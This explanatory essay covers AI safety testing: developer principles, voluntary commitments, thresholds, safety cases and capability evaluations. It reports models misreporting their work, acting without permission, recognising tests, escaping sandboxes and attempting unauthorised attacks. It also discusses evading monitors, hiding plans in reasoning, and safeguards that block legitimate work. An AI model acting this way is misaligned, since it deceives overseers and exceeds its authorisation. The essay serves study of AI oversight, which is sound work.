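# Safety testing and scientific rigour in AI development: what "built and tested for safety" requires

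## Where the promise comes from and what it says

Safety testing of artificial intelligence (AI) means trying out an AI system under controlled conditions to learn whether and how it can cause harm. The companies that build the systems do most of this testing themselves, and since 2018 several of them have made public promises about it. In June 2018, Google promised that its AI would "be built and tested for safety" and would meet high standards of scientific excellence. Groups of companies gave governments more detailed promises in 2023 and 2024, and legislators have since turned parts of those promises into law.

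### Two of Google's seven principles

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the company's AI Principles on June 7, 2018, while employees were protesting against Google's work for the US military on recognising drone footage, as 9to5Google's *Google’s AI principles focus on social benefits & accountability* (2018) recounted. Dozens quit over the contract, Project Maven, and thousands signed a petition, according to Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance*. In the principles, Google responded to the protest by listing four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons. Safety testing was in a separate list, as the third of seven general objectives. Google introduced all seven as "concrete standards" that would govern its research and products, so it is fair to read them as standards.

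Principle 3, "Be built and tested for safety", is three sentences long. In the first, Google promises to keep applying strong safety and security practices "to avoid unintended results that create risks of harm". The word *unintended* narrows the promise. It covers a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose, but less obviously one that helps a criminal write malware on request. Google dealt with abuse under principle 7, where it promised to work to limit harmful applications but did not mention tests.

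Google next promises to design its systems to be "appropriately cautious" and to "seek to" develop them in line with best practices in AI safety research. The wording is hedged, but it refers to a standard outside the company, so a critic can compare how Google develops its systems with what safety researchers recommend in a given year.

Only the last sentence concerns testing. "In appropriate cases", Google will test AI technologies in constrained environments, closed-off settings where a mistake cannot reach anyone, and monitor them after deployment. The phrase "in appropriate cases" appears to apply to the monitoring as well as the tests. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a recent constrained environment, a sandbox that imitates online services and known attacks, where the company can try out AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) without exposing the public web to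 them. Although the heading calls for AI to be tested, Google commits only to testing some AI, in cases it picks. The company named no pass mark and did not promise to publish results or to finish testing before release.

Principle 6, "Uphold high standards of scientific excellence", starts from the scientific method and a commitment to "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration". Google *aspires* to high standards in its work on AI, and says that it *will* share knowledge by publishing educational materials, best practices and research, so that more people can build useful applications. The principle is about the science of making AI. Google does not state that its safety tests should meet scientific standards or that outsiders should see the results, though a reader who puts the two principles together will probably, and sensibly, conclude both.

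The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018), published the day after the announcement, called the policy broad and useless, with "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". The complaint is accurate about testing, but "useless" goes too far for the policy as a whole, because critics can later compare a promise to follow best practice or publish research with what Google did.

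### What the revision of February 2025 changed

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the seven objectives with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google explained in *Responsible AI*, the post announcing the change, that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Engadget pointed out that the post did not list what had changed, and its report covered the largest deletion, the list of applications that Google would not pursue. The revised text, Google's *AI Principles*, also changed the two principles on testing and science.

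| Google in 2018 | Google after the revision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests "in appropriate cases" | "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" | Reworded; the condition is gone |
| Tests "in constrained environments" | No counterpart | Dropped |
| Systems "appropriately cautious" | No counterpart | Dropped |
| "avoid unintended results that create risks of harm" | "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" | Reworded |
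| Development in line with "best practices in AI safety research" | Investment in "industry-leading approaches to advance safety and security research and benchmarks" | Reworded |
| Scientific method and open inquiry | Both kept, with "rapid iteration" between them | Moved under "bold innovation" |
| "integrity" and "high standards of scientific excellence" | No counterpart | Dropped |
| Publishing educational materials, best practices and research | "sharing our learnings with the ecosystem" | Reworded |

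The new wording also strengthens the promise in some ways. Testing is no longer limited to cases Google considers appropriate, and "unintended or harmful" covers deliberate misuse, which the old phrase arguably left out. Sharing knowledge now appears in the same sentence as safety research, whereas the 2018 version presented it as a means of building applications.

What Google removed, however, were mostly the things an outsider could check. Either a company ran a test in a closed environment or it did not, whereas "rigorous" is an opinion about a test. Following best practice means meeting other people's standard, and a company can invest in research without meeting any. "Avoid" became "mitigate", which allows for some harm to remain. And "sharing our learnings" names no form that the sharing must take, where the old text at least named publication. (That older promise had led an uneven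 life already: a PDF edition of the 2018 principles, also titled *AI Principles*, leaves the whole paragraph out.)

A year later, Richardson and King (2026), writing for Google in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, called the principles "north star standards", which made them a general direction rather than the concrete standards they had been in 2018.

### The vocabulary of testing

The promises companies made to governments use more technical language than Google's principles do, and so does nearly everything written about AI testing since.

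A *model* is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A *system* is the model plus everything its maker has put around it, such as instructions, filters, tools or an app. Gemini 3 is a model. The version of Gemini that browses the web inside Google's Chrome is a system, and it has to ask the user before it pays for anything. According to Google's 2026 report, the company reviews the two separately. One forum at its laboratory Google DeepMind approves models, and other reviews cover applications. The separation makes sense because a model that is harmless in a spelling checker may be dangerous in a program with access to a bank account.

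Models also change during development. A *checkpoint* is a version of a model saved during training. Suppose a developer tests the March 1 checkpoint but releases the March 20 one. The published results then describe a model that nobody outside the company will use, and someone has to argue that they also apply to the released model.

An *evaluation* is a planned test that yields a result others can inspect. For example, a tester might ask a model two hundred questions about handling dangerous viruses and count the correct answers. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with fixed tasks and scoring, so that researchers can compare many models. Google's FACTS Leaderboard is a benchmark that measures how accurately models answer factual questions, including questions they must answer without looking anything up.

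In *red teaming*, people or programs try to make a system fail, changing their approach as they go instead of working from a fixed list of questions. A red teamer who wants a poison recipe from a chatbot may ask outright, then pose as a chemistry teacher, then ask for a short story in which a character explains the method. Google says one of its teams completed more than 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how often the attacks worked.

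A *safeguard* is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as a filter that stops a poison recipe from reaching the user. Testers can therefore examine separately what a product's model can do and whether its safeguards work.

*Internal use* means use of a model inside the company that made it, often before the public has heard of it. An unreleased model can already do damage if engineers let it write and run code on the company's own servers.

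A *safety framework* is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a *threshold*, a level of dangerous capability the developer set in advance. Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A recent one concerns a model's ability to systematically manipulate the people it talks to, at a scale that could do severe harm.

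A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, results and safeguards. Google publishes a shorter document called a model card, which its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) compares to a nutrition label. With Gemini 3, Google also published a separate report on how it had tested the model against the company's thresholds and why it judged the release safe.

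### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven US companies, including Google, agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is far more specific about testing than Google's principles were. The companies committed to internal and external red teaming before major public releases, covering biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias. They also committed to publishing reports on significant new models that would include the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial tests. A second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), followed in September with nearly the same wording.

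The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks. The policy archive AGORA holds the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

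### Four questions the promises leave open

The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the named examples. Read literally, they allowed a company to release a model equal to GPT-4 without testing it. The September version instead compared a new model with the same company's best existing one, which brought in companies that were catching up but still left out smaller, cheaper models that might reach more people. Both versions tied red teaming to public releases, so they didn't cover internal use. The Seoul signatories went further and agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

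The White House text describes the evaluation of models, including red teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry" with work still to do. The companies agreed to advance that research and to draw on independent experts, but no one specified how long a test should last or how hard the testers should try. An afternoon of testing and a three-month campaign could both be called red teaming. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, lists the details that would distinguish them: which internal groups and outside bodies run the evaluations, what resources they have, and how many weeks or months they get. Google's principle on scientific excellence would be the natural place for such a standard, but the company did not apply it to tests.

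Google's 2018 promise mentioned no outside party to check its safety testing. The 2023 commitments added outside red teamers and rewards for people who report flaws, but they "don't detail who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable" (Associated Press, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, PBS, 2023). In Seoul the companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could technically comply by explaining that they take no part. For Gemini 3, Google did give early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent firms including Apollo Research. But neither the 2023 nor the Seoul commitments, as worded, would have required it to choose those bodies or give them what they needed.

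The texts differ most on what should happen when a system fails a safety test. Google's 2018 principles set a general standard that likely benefits should substantially exceed foreseeable risks, but they include no rule for a system that does badly in a safety test. The White House text opens with a duty to make sure that products are safe before release, but its numbered commitments require companies to look for faults and report on them without specifying when a fault should stop a launch. Only the Seoul signatories tied results to a decision, committing "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds.

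On paper, that is a real stopping rule. Its weakness is that the developer sets the threshold, runs the test, and judges whether the remaining risk falls below the threshold. The signatories accepted that outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate", should have a say in setting the threshold, and that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it. They also kept the right to change their approach as the science develops. A company that changes its threshold shortly before a test owes the public an explanation, but the commitments give no one the power to forbid the change.

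## From a named danger to a decision to release

To keep a promise like the one sixteen companies made in Seoul, a developer has to turn a general worry, such as "AI could help hackers", into a decision about whether to release a particular model. The large developers do this in similar ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models, describes three companies' policies that all include conditions for halting development or release, tests of a model's full capabilities, and a schedule for those tests. The UK government had recommended the core of this approach in 2023, saying that developers should set thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards are missing.

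GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful model to follow through the steps because OpenAI published its reasoning in instalments while it was still deciding.

### GPT-6 Astra, step by step

The work starts with a description of how the harm would happen, specific enough to test. "The model is dangerous in cybersecurity" is too vague. A more useful description is "A criminal asks the model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, and the model writes a program that exploits it." Testers can then measure two abilities, finding flaws and writing programs that exploit them, and engineers know what kind of request to block. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described two ways Astra could cause harm. In one, a malicious user gets the model to attack someone. In the other, no malicious user is involved, and the model does the damage by taking actions that nobody authorised.

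The next step is to set a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

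OpenAI tested Astra against this definition while the model was still in development. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attack programs for known flaws. Its training data may have included information about those flaws, which would make the score weaker evidence of its ability, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack took over the computer once the browser opened a web file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control.

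Deciding whether that met the definition took judgement, as it can even when a threshold is carefully worded. The first condition refers to "many" systems, but the attacks OpenAI described in detail concern browsers and one operating system. OpenAI had to decide whether a model able to do this could do it in many other places, and it cautiously judged that it could.

OpenAI had also acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. On August 7, more than three weeks before it placed the model at that level, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work on the model.

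Acting early provides a safety margin, which is needed because tests tend to underestimate a model and training continues between them. A test may give too low a result because somebody else may find a better way of using the model. Suppose a developer believes a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 70 percent of a set of hacking tasks. If training can add 8 points between tests, and skilled outsiders usually get 6 points more out of a model than the developer's own testers do, the developer should act when its own tests show 56 percent. When there is no single score to subtract from, the developer can create a margin by treating a dangerous ability it cannot rule out as if it were confirmed.

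As a safeguard, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests where attackers try to persuade the model to comply, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still got through, so OpenAI also added programs that scan for signs of cyber abuse, stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and later checks for abuse that these measures miss.

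Each change to the safeguards produces an untested system, so the developer has to test again. OpenAI repeated attacks that had worked in earlier rounds, to make sure they no longer did, and started a new wave of red teaming. The red teaming was still going on when OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release on September 1. Earlier rounds may have given OpenAI good grounds for confidence, but ideally a developer finishes retesting before it decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

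A developer can release a model while restricting access to some of its functions. OpenAI released Astra but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with plans to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for the general public had more safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

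After release, OpenAI runs programs that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. Monitoring also has to include what others find. By the end of September, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows what people intend, and in one of the company's own tests Astra had made no attempt to attack forbidden targets. Different tests can give different results without either being wrong. But a finding like the Institute's is a reason to reconsider a release decision, because the developer made that decision with only what it knew at the time.

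80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) makes the harsher charge that OpenAI released Astra even though the model had recognised about half of the safety tests as tests and the testers had told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was safe. If this is right, it weakens OpenAI's evidence that Astra stays within its limits, because a model may behave well when it notices a test. The Critical rating still stands, since a model cannot fake a working attack on a browser. Restricting the hacking functions to trusted testers doesn't solve the problem, because the restriction guards against malicious users rather than against the model itself.

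### Claude Mythos 5 and the next threshold up

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. The news site gentic.news reported that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5, a model it released in June 2026, to have reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and still put protections in place for both. In 2025, Anthropic had similarly given Claude Opus 4 a higher level of protection without being certain that the model required it.

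Here the safeguards provide the safety margin, because they were already in place if Anthropic turned out to be wrong about CB-2. The same article argues that a threshold describing the final catastrophe pushes a developer towards answering "not crossed". That seems right, because showing that a model can help create a new weapon from start to finish requires evidence that is hard to get and dangerous to produce. Until testers have it, "not crossed" is the easy answer. The article proposes warning levels below the threshold. Once a model passes one, the developer would have to show that it is still below the threshold.

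Anthropic assessed its next big release, Claude Opus 5, partly by comparing it with an earlier model. The *System Card* (July 2026) starts from the finding that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is a sensible way to save work if the older assessment was sound, but any mistake in it carries over to the newer one. The comparison is of little use for a model more capable than any its developer has released before. By late September Anthropic had released Opus 5.5. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that it gave the company a clear edge at the high end of the market, and a developer needs fresh evidence for a model in that position.

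### What "built" adds to "tested"

In its heading, Google promised AI that would be *built* and tested for safety. If "built" means anything, test results must be able to require the developer to do more work on a model before release. A company that tested a model thoroughly, recorded everything wrong with it, and shipped it unchanged would not meet that standard.

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more willing to continue a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1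 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. The two changes may well be related, since a model that learns to get past obstacles can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI said it would look for the cause of the setback and continue training from the same underlying model, so the test results would guide the next round of training.

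Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a test stopping a launch, but it is limited evidence of caution. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on conduct, so the decision did not depend on a threshold of dangerous capability. An assistant that misreports its own work is also a bad product as well as a risky one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have served users well. A model that customers loved but safety staff wanted to stop would be a harder test of the promise.

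Developers can also build for safety before they have a model to test. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, traced that model's weaker performance in hacking and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. Lacking an ability is a stronger protection than refusing to use it, because an attacker has nothing to unlock. But people who defend computers or develop vaccines lose the use of that ability too.

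If engineers use test results to train a model until it passes a particular test, the pass may show only that the model has learned the test, so they should also check how it behaves elsewhere. OpenAI did this with a model made for long tasks. Staff who used the model saw failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI turned those failures into new tests and improved the model's results on them. It reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that the model then behaved more safely in real use too.

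### Why testing the final checkpoint comes too late

That episode happened inside the company, before any public release. Many of the promises in the previous section apply only at release, which encourages developers to concentrate on the last checkpoint. This is good enough for some dangers, because a chatbot can't give the public a poison recipe before it is released.

Testing the finished model before release is not enough if the model can do damage by itself. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a grader rewards the successes. Many of these tasks involve running code or using tools, and a model that breaks out of a task's environment can harm somebody long before there is a final checkpoint to examine. A model can also do harm while it is being evaluated, as happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI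 company Hugging Face during a test.

Internal use is the next opportunity to test a model. An engineer who lets a model work on the company's code may give it more access than any customer would. When the failures appeared in its model for long tasks, OpenAI paused staff access, changed the model, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and only then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that tests should resemble real use in kind and in length. A model that works for hours has many more chances to do something unwanted than one that answers a question.

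A third risk of internal use is that the new model helps to make the next one. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), when Anthropic has trained a model that goes beyond the existing frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model to help develop later ones, except in safety work, so that people can study it first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A test on release day would be too late, since the model might already have spent months helping to build its successor.

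Developers also have a commercial reason to test early. A bad result costs less to act on a third of the way through a training run than at the final checkpoint, when the developer has already paid for the training and probably promised customers a release date.

A model can gain abilities in its last weeks of training, so early tests do not replace late ones. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models during training and testing takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored work itself. The company has nevertheless moved toward checking models throughout development. In a statement on AI policy, it said that Astra had to pass a new compulsory alignment test before wider internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.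 The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, is narrower. It covers released models, but includes internal ones only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

### The safety case

By this stage a developer has results from different months, checkpoints and tests, and somebody has to explain why, taken together, they justify going ahead. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer should also be able to explain why its system is safe enough to train.

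A safety case has a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each smaller claim. A good one also lists its defeaters, the discoveries that would make the argument fail. In an invented example, a developer wants 200 of its engineers to use a new coding model on the company's servers. The claim is that this use will not lead to the model entering any computer outside the company over the next three months. The argument is that the model cannot get out, does not try to, and would be caught in time if it tried.

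| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot leave its sandbox | Testers and an older model attacked the sandbox 400 times and failed | The new model is a better hacker than the attackers were, or someone changes the network settings |
| The model does not try to leave | In 300 tests with an easy way out, it never took it | The model recognised the tests |
| Staff would stop an escape in time | Monitors caught 48 of 50 staged escapes, and staff ended each of those within ten minutes | All the staged escapes took place during office hours |

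The claim is deliberately limited to a named model, group of users and period. If any of these changes, the developer needs a new case. The defeaters show people what to watch for. For example, if an engineer alters the network settings in week five, the first row cannot be relied on until someone repeats the attacks.

Monitoring can fail in practice in the way the last row suggests. When one of OpenAI's models reached a public chatbot from a supposedly closed-off training run on September 20, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A safety case that cited the quick alert but omitted the slow response would have been misleading.

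Laying the argument out like this also exposes a common mistake, which is to assume that layers of protection fail independently. If each of the three layers has a 5 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 8,000 times (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But if there is also a 1 percent chance of something that defeats all three at once, such as a model able to break the sandbox, recognise the tests and hide its plans from the monitors, the total risk becomes about 1 percent, some eighty times higher. A safety case therefore needs evidence about such shared causes of failure as well as about each layer.

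OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI can soon match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

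Under the technical part of the guidelines, developers would review the training tasks, by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders to penalise cheating before a run continued. They would track how often the model recognises tests and block the run at set levels. They would hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it while planning something else. Developers would also attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the run itself, and keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported. Using current checkpoints addresses the first defeater in the table, an attacker weaker than the model it stands in for.

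OpenAI's guidelines would also let the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each veto a training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody responded to an urgent alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

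These would be real obstacles to a careless run, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the run to succeed. The guidelines also don't cover internal or external deployment. thezvi called them miles ahead of current practice but had two objections. He objected that they rely on listing the remaining risks, which is a fair worry because a list leaves out whatever nobody thought of. He also objected to their definition of an incident. He would count every attempt by a model to cross a line, even one that safeguards prevented or the model abandoned. He is surely right about that, since even an unsuccessful attempt disproves the claim that the model does not try.

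### When the developer can change the rule

A safety case is only as strict as the standard it has to meet, and a developer that writes its own standard can also change it. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

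Anthropic's reasoning is about competition. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks every developer should have to do, and in its risk reports the company may distinguish the danger a model poses from the danger it adds when rivals already offer similar models. In November, Amodei called a six-week delay to the training of Anthropic's next model "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, a company that pauses may lose its influence and delay the danger to the public by only a few weeks.

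In place of the old pledge, Anthropic offered more openness. It would publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of planned safety work. It would also give senior executives, the board and an outside trust a say over big advances in capability, and "work towards a practice of" having outsiders review the reports.

thezvi's reply, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, was that this is a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Anthropic can change it at any time, so outsiders are left with trust, and the company had just broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He also found a tension inside the policy. If the measures Anthropic wants for the whole industry are what safety takes, and Anthropic does less, then by its own account it is not doing enough.

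The argument from competition is also weak because every company can use it. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Several frameworks contain clauses like this, so a release by the least careful developer can allow all the others to loosen their rules without breaking a promise.

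A developer can also change a threshold without changing any of its commitments. In version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic reworded CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks such changes, the earlier description focused on help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its best scientist could meet the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic may have meant the stricter sense all along, but a reader who compares "below CB-2" in two system cards needs to know which wording applied to each.

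Some evidence from 2026 favours discretion, because companies did more than their thresholds required. No threshold obliged Anthropic to give Mythos 5 the protections for CB-2, or OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic says that no safety incident prompted its six-week delay. But the same discretion allows companies to do less, and the outcome then depends on the people making the decision. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn because he thought the companies were not nearly careful enough. In his resignation essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he urged people to look beyond particular rules and laws to the culture of the companies.

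OpenAI has since proposed common limits on capability, so that no single company sets the threshold. Under the proposal from Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, each developer would show that its safeguards are adequate before passing a limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1. They left open who would enforce the limits. To assess a model's capability, they favour measuring how well it predicts text, together with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the text-prediction measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some improvements in reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but outsiders cannot check them because the company calculated them with internal code.

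## Measuring what a model is able to do

OpenAI measured what GPT-6 Astra could do and judged from the results that it had reached the Critical level. Every rule that ties a safeguard to a dangerous ability needs such a measurement. Testers can't allow real harm, such as a poisoning, in order to measure it, so they measure something safer and infer the danger from that.

Testers use three main methods. Question sets measure what a model knows, long tasks that require tools measure what it can carry out by itself, and trials with people measure how much it helps someone who would otherwise be stuck. Each method is more realistic than the one before it, and generally harder to run.

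### Question sets

Testers give the model written questions, sometimes with images, and compare its answers with a key prepared by experts. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment and how to fix it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), models answered question sets like this one. Each question came with 4 to 10 statements, and the model had to identify all the true ones. Tossing a coin for every statement gives a 1 in 16 (2⁴) chance of getting a four-statement question right and a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance for a ten-statement question. Because guessing adds so little, even a low score can be a good result.

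Testers therefore need a human score for comparison. SecureBio gave parts of the test to three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22 percent, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 percent on their own, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The expert figure depends on the conditions too. The experts whose scores Zhang and colleagues used had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except colleagues and language models. They would probably have scored higher with more time and a colleague's help.

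A question set is quick to run, and testers can use it again on the next model. A bad score is reassuring, because a model that can't say why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through one. A good score is harder to interpret, because experts write the questions in expert language and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner looking at a dish of dead cells has to work out which facts are relevant. In November 2026 OpenAI tried to narrow this gap with BioBasicsBench, a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the tasks use raw experimental data, because older benchmarks rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. The model still only interprets data, and nobody does any physical lab work during the test.

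### Long tasks with tools

For a tool-using task, testers give the model a goal, a computer and a harness (the software that lets it run commands and keep notes), then leave it to work. They score what it achieved rather than what it wrote. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, testers hide a piece of text (the flag) inside a vulnerable system, and a model that produces the text must have broken into the system.

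The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, on both short and long tasks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, but an intruder in a company network has to string dozens of steps together. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

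Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and was the first model to finish any. AISI also counted the steps each model completed. Without that count, a model that failed at step 31 would get the same zero as one that failed at step 2. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished 6 of 10 attempts. With ten attempts each, chance could account for some of the increase. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that involves the kind of technology that runs industrial equipment and that no model had completed before. The April checkpoint had failed in the part that consisted of ordinary office computing,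 so AISI learned little from the failure about how the model would handle industrial equipment. Long tasks often have this problem, because a model that gets stuck at an early step never reaches the steps that test the ability the testers wanted to measure.

A completed attempt is strong evidence of what a model can do. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. It did not conclude the same about well-defended systems, because the test, "The Last Ones", had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The result therefore sets only a minimum for what the model can do in a real network.

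Testers can also convert performance on many tasks into human working time, as METR does with software tasks. Suppose a model completes nine in ten of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, half of those that take six hours, and one in ten of those that take thirty. Its 50 percent time horizon is six hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that this does not measure how long the model can run. The model may do six hours of human work in twenty minutes.

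METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, and a model that usually fails at longer tasks is unlikely to automate a research programme. The estimate also fitted the earlier trend and METR's other observations, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

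### Trials with people

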